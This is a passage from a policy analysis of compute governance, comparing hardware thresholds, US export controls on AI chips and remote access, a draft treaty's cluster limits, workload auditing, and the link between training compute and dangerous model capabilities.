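in a year. For 750 H100s, roughly the size at which BIS's November 2026 control on remote access begins, the result is about 9 × 10²⁴. That is just under the EU's 10²⁵, but modest changes in the assumptions take it over. The table below keeps utilisation at 40% and takes the B200's speed from its TPP of about 36,000.

| Hardware and precision | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
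|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 2 × 10²³ | 50 years |
| 750 H100s, 16-bit | 9 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 750 H100s, 8-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6½ months |
| 750 B200s, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5½ months |
| 750 B200s, 8-bit | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 months |

A developer with 750 H100s could cross the EU's threshold by extending its training run by less than four weeks. Developers usually avoid very long runs because newer chips and methods overtake them, but one who cannot get more chips may accept the delay.

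Lower precision has a larger effect, and it is an established technique. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training of its V3 model. A threshold in TPP does not reflect the gain, but the draft treaty accounts for it in a separate limit on training runs. That limit counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw number performed, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not lower a developer's count.

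Newer chips weaken a threshold only if it is set as a number of chips. A limit of 750 chips would allow more than twice as much computing power once buyers moved from the H100 to the B200. A limit of 12 million TPP would allow only about 330 B200s, which have the same total computing power as 750 H100s. For this reason alone, an aggregate threshold should be in TPP or H100-equivalents.

Neither unit accounts for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would therefore have to drop to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep guarding against the same ability. They conclude that states would also have to restrict some AI research, because the scheme would otherwise need to monitor consumer computers. Their draft also lets the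 head of the treaty's technical body change the cluster threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. That power would help with a sudden advance, but a threefold improvement each year would make any hardware threshold unworkable within a few years.

### American thresholds since 2023

The 2023 executive order set a very high threshold for reporting clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed, or about 50,000 at its 8-bit speed. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order left the precision unclear, so a company with 70,000 H100s could not tell whether it had to report them. A cluster at the 16-bit threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's separate reporting threshold for most models, in about a month. A cluster half that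 size could do it in two months without being reportable itself, although the developer would still have had to report the model. The order therefore relied on the model threshold to cover slower runs, and the cluster threshold mainly identified sites that could produce such models quickly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the definition had been tested much in practice.

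BIS took a different approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, published that same month. The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. One let a buyer outside the most restricted countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. The limit applied to the owner of the chips and counted shipments from all exporters, so a buyer could not get a new allowance by changing supplier. Before using the exception, the exporter had to have the buyer certify that the order would not put the buyer over the limit. The exporter also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

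BIS justified the small-order allowance by saying these quantities were well below what the most advanced models need. At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is a fifth of the 2023 order's threshold for models but twice the EU's.

Larger orders counted towards a cap for each country. The cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, and a government could double it by giving security assurances. Data-centre companies that passed vetting had their own limits outside the cap. In each country, such a company could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to require. BIS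 at least began these limits from an estimate of the computing power needed for a particular purpose, whereas the thresholds for individual chips seem to follow the products on sale.

None of these limits was tested. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Legal 500 recounts, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

In the meantime BIS had considered another set of tiers. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March 2026 that draft regulations would require American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, with conditions that depended on how much a company wanted to buy. According to an account from Fudan University, the lightest tier reportedly covered purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent. Freifeld (2026), citing a document, reported for Reuters that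 foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and that for 200,000 or more the United States might demand investment in American data centres or security guarantees.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from interagency review on 13 March, about a week after the first reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said it had only ever been a draft. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine global AI dominance with national security. The tiers still show how much computing power a "small" cluster can have when a rule counts the latest chips. The GB300 is at least as fast as the B200, so 1,000 of them equal more than 2,200 H100s and could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four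 months.

The next table puts the main thresholds side by side. It again assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Threshold | Group | Size in H100s | FLOP in one year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | site, network or shared work | 16 | 2 × 10²³ | proposal |
| November 2026 rule | computing available to restricted companies | 750 | 9 × 10²⁴ | in force |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders | one owner's purchases in a year | 1,700 | 2 × 10²⁵ | rescinded |
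| March 2026 draft, lightest tier | one company's purchase | more than 2,200 | 3 × 10²⁵ | withdrawn |
| Diffusion Rule, country cap | chips installed in a country | 50,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | rescinded |
| 2023 executive order | one networked data centre | 100,000 | 1 × 10²⁷ | revoked |

### Why the draft treaty starts at 16

The draft treaty's threshold is so low because it is meant to support a ban. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or half that with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues think the training that 16 chips can do in a realistic time is probably acceptable, as long as states also restrict research, but they accept that the threshold might have to fall to eight chips.

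The definition also has a memory test. A cluster is covered if its chips together have more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB, even if their arithmetic is slow. This matters a great deal for chips like Nvidia's H20, which has 96 GB of memory. Under the TPP limit alone, someone could keep 106 H20s outside the monitored sites, with around 10,000 GB of memory between them. The memory test reduces that to 13. It also limits H200s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but 141 GB each, to nine. For gaming cards the arithmetic limit comes first, at 47 RTX 4090s.

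Scher and colleagues are unsure whether states could locate sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. Finding small clusters would depend mostly on whistleblowers, sales records and interviews with data-centre technicians. They consider a variation that would start with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and extend to smaller ones in stages as inspectors gained capacity, but this would give a cheating state more time to hide the smaller clusters.

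Once a cluster is covered, the state must list its location, its chips with their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, chips that were lost, damaged or resold stopped counting towards the country cap. The stricter rule makes sense wherever an owner could free up room under a limit by claiming that chips had failed.

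A threshold of 16 H100s looks defensible for a treaty that bans training runs only a few times larger than a cluster of that size could manage. It would be hard to justify for a registry meant only to identify who could train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because 16 H100s would need about 50 years to do that.

### Splitting across owners

The Diffusion Rule shows how buyers can get around a limit per owner. Its small-order allowance renewed every January, so a buyer could take 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. A White House fact sheet issued with the rule said that small orders would not count towards the national caps. Ten companies under common control might therefore have tried to claim 17,000 H100s a year between them, outside the caps.

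BIS anticipated some of this. The allowance excluded sales through distributors and sales to companies whose ultimate parent was in one of the most restricted countries. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS limited the share of their computing power that certain approved companies could place abroad, counting everything their parents and subsidiaries owned. A registry could use that wider definition of an owner from the start. It should measure what an owner holds as well as what it buys in a year, because a training run can use old chips alongside new ones.

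Under the draft treaty, states may not break up a cluster to take it below the threshold, and chips outside the monitored sites may not be rotated between locations to defeat monitoring. Both rules depend on intent, which is hard to prove when a company can give an ordinary business reason for having two small sites. They are probably most useful after an investigation has found records of that intent.

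### Training over distant sites

Splitting hardware between sites only helps an evader if the sites can still train one model. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), eight groups of chips each trained their own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before combining the changes, to reduce the need for fast links. In experiments on small language models, this matched the performance of constant synchronisation while using 500 times less communication.

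The company Prime Intellect then used this method to train a larger model over the public internet. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) by up to 14 servers at a time on three continents. The usual approximation, six times parameters times tokens, gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the total at which the draft treaty requires approval. Each server had only eight H100s, so if every server had stood in its own building, no site would have exceeded 16 H100s. The clause on shared work would still have made them a single covered cluster, but an authority would first have had to learn about the collaboration.

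This run still used only about a fiftieth of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3. The public experiments show that an ordinary internet connection is enough for medium-sized runs, but they do not establish that hidden groups of 16 chips could train a leading model. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its Gemini model across several of its own data centres, linked by fast private connections, so a single building is too narrow a unit for counting the largest developers' chips.

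This worries the treaty's designers because five groups of 16 H100s could together complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, if the distance between them didn't slow training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even sites with around 5,000 chips could combine for a large run, and that a ban would push cheaters towards this arrangement. Without a ban, they expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres. A scheme that only requires registration gives developers less reason to scatter their chips, so it can use a higher threshold per site.

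The memory test gives some protection here. With a method like DiLoCo, each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model and the extra data needed for training, which together often take about 16 bytes per parameter. A site with 1,280 GB of memory could train a model of at most 80 billion parameters, however many other sites took part. Methods that use less memory could raise that limit, so the test slows evasion more than it prevents it.

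A scheme might also use network speed to exempt groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection deliberately kept fast enough to send text to users but too slow to share training updates. If training can work with a five-hundredth of the usual traffic, as the *DiLoCo* result suggests, the authority has to set the speed cap far lower than it would for ordinary training, and revise it when methods improve.

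This favours registering sites by location and total TPP, which inspectors can verify, with a rule that combines sites when they work on the same job. A network speed of 25 or 100 Gbit/s between sites can serve as evidence that they are linked, but the lack of such a connection should not be enough to treat them as separate.

### Data centres without AI chips

Data centres that have no covered chips need to be registered too, because otherwise an authority cannot tell an innocent site from an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart outline a process for verifying limits on training in which the authority excludes sites that could not support a large run, probably by relying on operators' declarations and confirming them by inspection. The authority therefore has to know about a site before it can exclude it. Covered chips can also be installed later, most easily in a building that already has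 the power supply and cooling.

Such a list can expose inconsistencies in other records. If a Malaysian data centre reported a sharp rise in power use but no GPU imports under the country's planned disclosure rule, officials would know to question it, although ordinary servers might explain the rise.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, regardless of which chips they use. An AI registry could collect little more from the same operators than each site's address, owner, power capacity and whether it has AI chips. Only sites with AI chips would face the full duties.

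A data-centre registry can miss small clusters. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the ratio implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for large facilities, a 500-kilowatt site could run about 500 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need only about 16 kilowatts, which many office buildings could supply. A registry can therefore support a threshold in the high hundreds of chips or above, but a threshold of 16 depends on tracing the chips themselves.

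## Which uses and users count: training, inference and remote access

A scheme could certify the chips, the companies that hold them or the work they do. Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a software firm, which trains a language model on them. A chip certificate would give each H100's specifications and serial number, which never change. A holder certificate would describe the cloud company, the software firm or both, and would go out of date when the rental ended. A workload certificate would attest that the chips were training a particular model, which might stop being true within hours.

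Remote access, which means renting chips over a network, gives a customer most of the benefits of owning them. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed that Kimi, a leading Chinese model, was trained on Nvidia Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If the chips were in Thailand, a chip registry could have listed their correct address and owner, but it would have shown the Chinese developer only if it also recorded rentals.

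### Why one chip serves every use

Training sets a model's parameters by giving it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to process one token in inference, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training needs about six per parameter per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. Nearly all the arithmetic in both is multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that can do one can generally do the other.

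Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, many times. A program scores the attempts, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more computing time than the training steps. A scheme that exempted inference would therefore have to count these attempts as training, or a developer could leave much of the computing time out of its reports.

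Scientific computing outside AI simulates physical systems such as the weather or the flow of air over a wing. These simulations often use 64-bit numbers, which the H100 also handles well, at 34 trillion operations per second in its ordinary processing units. A weather centre and an AI laboratory might therefore buy the same chip. The weather centre might also train AI models on past weather, so knowing the customer would not be enough to tell how the chip is used.

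### Certifying the holder

American export controls already depend partly on who holds the chips, since the licence requirement applies to companies from restricted countries even when they operate abroad. An exporter selling to a subsidiary in Germany must therefore find out who ultimately owns it. The restricted countries are Macau and those in BIS's Country Group D:5, which The Vanguard USA says includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance confirming that the requirement applied to these companies even while BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

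There is also a safety argument for regulating holders. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a statute that covers large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. They argue that rules on uses burden everyone who adopts AI and indirectly discourage development. Rules on models, they add, soon become outdated because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They point to finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the company because its products change quickly.

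Under this approach, a compute scheme would not need to classify every job, because a covered developer would have duties for all its hardware. It works best when the harm comes from a few companies that regulators can identify in advance. It would do less about a small company that trains a dangerous model on rented chips, or one that rents chips on behalf of someone else.

### The American control on data centres

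The November 2026 rule combines tests of the chip, the holder and the workload. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to supply data centres that serve restricted companies, but only if the supplier knows that they serve such companies.

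The controls cover the processors in category 3A090, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. American rules often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers who know of a prohibited use can't rely on this exemption, even if the chips are built into a foreign server.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates the number as 223 for Nvidia's B300, compared with 758 for the H100. Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so a customer would cross the threshold with its fourth rack.

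The rule counts the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of the data centre's total size. According to WilmerHale, it adds together the access of all such companies at a data centre, so ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. The rule also combines access across linked data centres, even if the link is only digital.

But the count covers only a single data centre or linked group. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated cloud companies, 3,500 in total, while each company stayed below the threshold. If the developer used them all for one training run, BIS might argue that the sites had become linked, but each company would know only about its own 700. A registry that recorded rentals under the customer's name could show the total.

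The rule applies to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads it as also covering a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for such a company or supplies models to one.

A supplier must therefore obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. This rule is sensible because a supplier would otherwise benefit from not asking.

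The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts using chips it already has to provide prohibited access, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs permission, even if the operator played no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already giving restricted companies a "significant" amount of computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant", although the 12 million TPP threshold is a reasonable guess.

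BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 control on chips supplied "for an entity" from a restricted country. It now says that this phrase has always covered a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. This matters most for small sites that the new threshold does not cover.

The following examples assume that the supplier knows the facts, that the data centre has no links to other data centres, and that BIS's reading of the older control is correct.

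| H100s that Chinese companies use | Does supplying the data centre need a licence? |
|---|---|
| one company rents 700 of 5,000 in Japan | no |
| one company rents 800 of 5,000 in Japan | yes, under the new control |
| ten companies rent 80 each of 5,000 in Japan | yes, under the new control |
| one company rents 60 of 100 in Japan | yes, under the older control |
| one company rents 2,000 of 5,000 in Virginia | no, because the chips never left the United States |

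Computing rented from an American data centre is a large gap in the new control. National Law Review explains that the control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so its terms do not cover such rentals. A scheme meant to find out who is training powerful models would also need to cover domestic data centres.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". A certification scheme that regulates how people use chips after the sale would have a clearer legal basis if the law creating it explicitly granted that power.

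### The exemption and the added destinations

The new control does not apply when the supplier files an online report and the data centre provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The rule requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such tasks, and according to A&O Shearman the exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The exemption is the only part of the control that depends directly on what the computing power is used for, and it seems to cover any number of chips.

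A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight counts the United Arab Emirates as a sixth new destination, but A&O Shearman explains that the rule requires a licence there only where a separate rule from July 2026 would already require one. BIS applies a presumption of approval to applications for the Emirates and decides those for the other five countries case by case.

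Monthly reports replace the licence for American-owned buyers in those five countries. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. That is much of what a chip registry would need to know about a sale. But the list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could learn that 500 H100s went to a site in Johor without being able to recognise one of them elsewhere.

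### Telling uses apart

The easiest evidence of use to collect is a declaration, such as the report on recommender systems. An inspector cannot detect a lie from the declaration alone, but it makes someone responsible for the statement and can be compared with other records.

Customer checks establish who is renting and who owns the renter. The January 2026 policy on selling chips like the H200 to China, published in the Federal Register, already requires the buyer to screen customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. These checks suit rules about who can use the chips, but they reveal little about what customers use them for, since a properly identified customer can start a different job at any time.

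Workload classification means inferring the kind of work from how the machines behave, ideally without reading the customer's code or data. A large training run tends to keep many chips busy for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic as they exchange updates. Inference for the public usually rises and falls with demand and needs smaller groups of chips. A physical simulation may produce traffic similar to training but use 64-bit arithmetic. Training and inference are hardest to tell apart in what may be the most important cases, because reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, and a company can run inference at a steady rate to produce training data. A customer who wants to hide a training run can also break it into pieces or add pauses, though this slows the run.

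Hardware might eventually supply better evidence. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report on an interdisciplinary workshop about mechanisms that could verify how much computing power a training run used and how its cluster was arranged and where it was located. They think such mechanisms could support reporting while protecting trade secrets, but they leave open how best to build them and say that robust, scalable versions need further research. A scheme that starts soon would have to rely on operators' records and people to check them.

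Auditors can compare a declaration with job logs, electricity use and customer invoices, and can rerun part of a job to see whether it gives the recorded result. They don't have to check everything. If a company spends 5% of its machine-hours on undeclared work, and an auditor examines *n* hours at random and always recognises such work, the chance of finding some is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which passes 95% at 59 hours. For undeclared work that takes up 1% of the hours, the auditor would need about 300. Sampling is therefore quite efficient for machines that the auditor knows about, but it finds nothing on the others, however large the sample.

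### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed recent proposal for certifying workloads is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power. The categories might be AI research and development, safety research and inference for outside customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like the results to be public but does not consider that essential.

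The purpose is to make it possible to slow, or "pace", AI development, for instance by limiting AI R&D to 10% of a company's computing power. Auditors would have to establish that the computing power they can see is used as the company says, and that the company has no other computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s but shows auditors only 90,000, of which 9,000 are used for AI R&D. It appears to meet the 10% limit, but if the hidden 10,000 are also used for AI R&D, the true share is 19%.

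Lifland argues that nearly all limits on AI research depend on this kind of verification, including limits that don't mention computing power. For example, to enforce a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model internally, auditors would have to know that none of the company's internal work runs the model. They would also have to separate internal from external work, and check that the company was not doing its own AI research with a model it had released to customers. A company could evade a rule requiring approval before large training runs by training on machines the auditors had not seen. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs some check that the company has not switched them off on hidden machines. Lifland's main exception is a measure as drastic as shutting down the chips.

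Lifland gives another reason for looking beyond training runs. If a rule delays those runs but lets research on algorithms continue, unused improvements build up. Progress could then jump when regulators approve the next run, and others could steal the improvements in the meantime. A limit on R&D would slow the research itself, but auditors would need to know which computing power is being used for research. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

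The argument for a complete inventory is convincing, but it is less clear that every limit needs a full breakdown of a company's work. For example, auditors could enforce a ban on large training runs by checking only whether any were under way, without deciding what counted as safety research.

It would often be difficult to decide whether a project counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count, but it also makes the model more useful, perhaps for AI research. A company under a limit on AI R&D would have reason to classify every doubtful project as safety research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, face the same difficulty with their idea of pacing, in which companies would move resources away from the riskiest research once automated AI R&D passed a danger threshold. They recommend speeding up the development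 of verification technology, and are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages.

A coarser division between computing sold to outside customers and all other computing would be easier to audit, because auditors could check it against invoices and network traffic. But it would treat safety research as harshly as other research, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to encourage safety work. It would also leave unsolved the problem of outside customers who do AI research for the company.

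Companies can also object on grounds of confidentiality. A competitor who learned that a developer had moved a third of its chips from serving customers to research could guess that a new model was coming. To prevent this, auditors could publish only whether the company had met its limit. But the auditors would still need access to records about unreleased models, and each additional person with access could leak them.

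The objection that a company could be using unmonitored computing power is the hardest to answer from inside the company. Auditors can compare purchase records with the machines they find, but the company might rent chips abroad through an intermediary. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million frontier AI chips could remain unaccounted for, which suggests that such rentals would be possible. Developers' disclosures would therefore be much more credible if a registry also recorded what cloud companies rented out and to whom.

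### A recommender cluster that trains a language model

Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s in a Japanese data centre to recommend products. The chips total about 32 million TPP, well over the threshold, but the supplier has filed its report and the recommender exemption applies. Six months later, the retailer switches 500 of the chips to training a language model to answer customers' questions.

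The new system generates text, so it does not qualify for the exemption. Whether the data centre now needs a licence depends on which chips count. The 500 chips amount to about 8 million TPP, so the data centre would be below the threshold if only they counted. But the exemption applies only when the access is exclusively for recommender systems, which suggests that all 2,000 chips count once the retailer uses some of them for anything else. This stricter reading is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to measure how the retailer divides its chips from day to day.

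On that reading, the change of use is a transfer that requires permission, and the data-centre operator is responsible for it. The operator may not know that the use has changed. It has checked who owns the retailer, and the owner is still the same. The chips have not moved either, so the holder and chip certificates would still be accurate, and only a workload certificate would now be false.

Classifying the workload from outside might not reveal the change, because some recent recommender systems use the same basic architecture as language models and train on many chips at once. The job logs would be more informative, provided the operator keeps them where the retailer cannot edit them. An auditor could pick jobs from the logs and ask to see what each one produced.

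The timing of audits also matters. If the retailer switched all 2,000 chips to training language models, at 40% utilisation they could match the training computation of DeepSeek-V3 in about seven weeks. An annual inspection could easily miss that, and so could a quarterly one if the retailer knew the date. For a cluster of this size, it would be safer to waive the licence only if the chips stay on the registry and the operator keeps job logs and accepts unannounced checks. These conditions would be a small burden for a retailer that uses its chips only to recommend products.

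## Scope by catastrophic misuse: the case for a narrow scheme

Job logs and unannounced checks may be a small burden for one retailer, but they would be a heavy one if every owner of AI chips had to accept them. The usual way to justify such duties, and also to limit them, is to aim them at catastrophic misuse. This means deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. The argument for a narrow scheme goes as follows:

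1. The gravest misuse requires highly capable models.
2. Highly capable models require large amounts of compute.
3. That compute is in a small number of places.
4. States that disagree about much else can agree to prevent mass harm.
5. Therefore a scheme should cover only the hardware that can build or run such models.

The argument is weakest on running models, which the conclusion mentions alongside building them. Building a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a single server can be enough to run a copy.

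### Biological and cyber capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous skills, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. O'Gara and colleagues also cite OpenAI's October 2024 finding that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. These results are about knowledge and planning. Someone would still have to do the laboratory work, so the results don't show how much a model would help a novice.

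The cyber evidence is more direct because a model can carry out the attack itself in a simulated network. AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began to complete expert-level tasks, which usually require ten years' experience. In April 2026 it saw some of the largest improvements it had yet recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. O'Gara and colleagues had judged that models had limited capability to help cause large-scale harm. That judgement now looks dated, at least for cyberattacks, although AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

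Lesser kinds of misuse need far less capable models. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) divided past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into tasks, such as writing posts or generating images, and measured the compute that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need for them. Ten Nvidia V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017, were enough for every campaign, even at the upper estimates. Each of the legitimate jobs in the study, including protein-structure prediction and transcription for call centres, needed more compute than any of the campaigns. A threshold low enough to cover the campaigns would therefore cover these jobs too. Puri had to assume that models of this size are good enough for such campaigns to succeed, which nobody has fully established.

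The evidence supports a link between grave misuse and advanced models, at least when a dangerous skill first appears, but it does not support using the same scheme against ordinary fraud.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

Scaling laws are regular relationships that developers have found between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better usually also perform better on practical tasks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

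The link looks weaker in more recent figures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists it beside estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
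| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 22 points more than the original GPT-4 with less than a third of the training compute. It also matches Grok 4 with perhaps a ninetieth of the compute. Both Chinese models are below the EU's 10²⁵ presumption threshold, although the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds. The comparison with Grok 4 is rough, since Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative and Moonshot had six more months of published research to draw on. The scores also measure general ability and are weak evidence of how much a model could help with weapons. Epoch AI lists no training compute for the highest-scoring models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5, so these figures cannot show whether the best models still need the most compute.

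### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Models can now do more with less compute mainly because algorithms have become more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, close to the draft treaty's factor of three, but the plausible range is 1.8 to 5.3.

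Puri found an even faster drop in the model size needed for a fixed benchmark score, about tenfold in a year among more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. Some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train, because developers can train it on much more text. But size largely determines what hardware a user needs to run a model.

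Suppose a government sets a line at 10²⁵ FLOP because models with that much training have just become dangerous. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the same ability requires

10²⁵ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP

The table shows this for factors of three and six. A factor of six is slightly faster than the upper end of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The table also gives the number of H100s that could do the training in one year at 40% utilisation.

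| Years since the line was set | FLOP needed at 3× a year | H100s | FLOP needed at 6× a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 800 | 10²⁵ | 800 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 270 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 130 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 90 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 30 | 4.6 × 10²² | 4 |

At the slower rate, the line is ten times too high after about 25 months. At the faster rate this takes 15 months, and before the end of the third year a developer could train the dangerous model on fewer than the draft treaty's 16 H100s. An authority would therefore have to revise its line at least once a year, without knowing the rate to within a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that the compute needed for dangerous skills falls at the same rate as the compute needed for general ones, and nobody has measured whether it does.

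Meanwhile, the same threshold covers more and more models as developers' budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering dozens of developers whose models are unremarkable by then, while missing a small, efficient model with the skill that originally worried the government.

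Sastry and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the compute needed for any given level of ability falls, but the compute needed at the frontier keeps rising, so a few large developers will probably still reach each new level first. A hardware scheme can then give warning of new dangers even if it cannot contain old ones. How useful the warning is depends on how soon everyone else catches up.

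### The open-weight lag

Most people who want to misuse a model will not train one, since they can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to run and modify. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of eight points on its index.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open model at the time, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months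 older.

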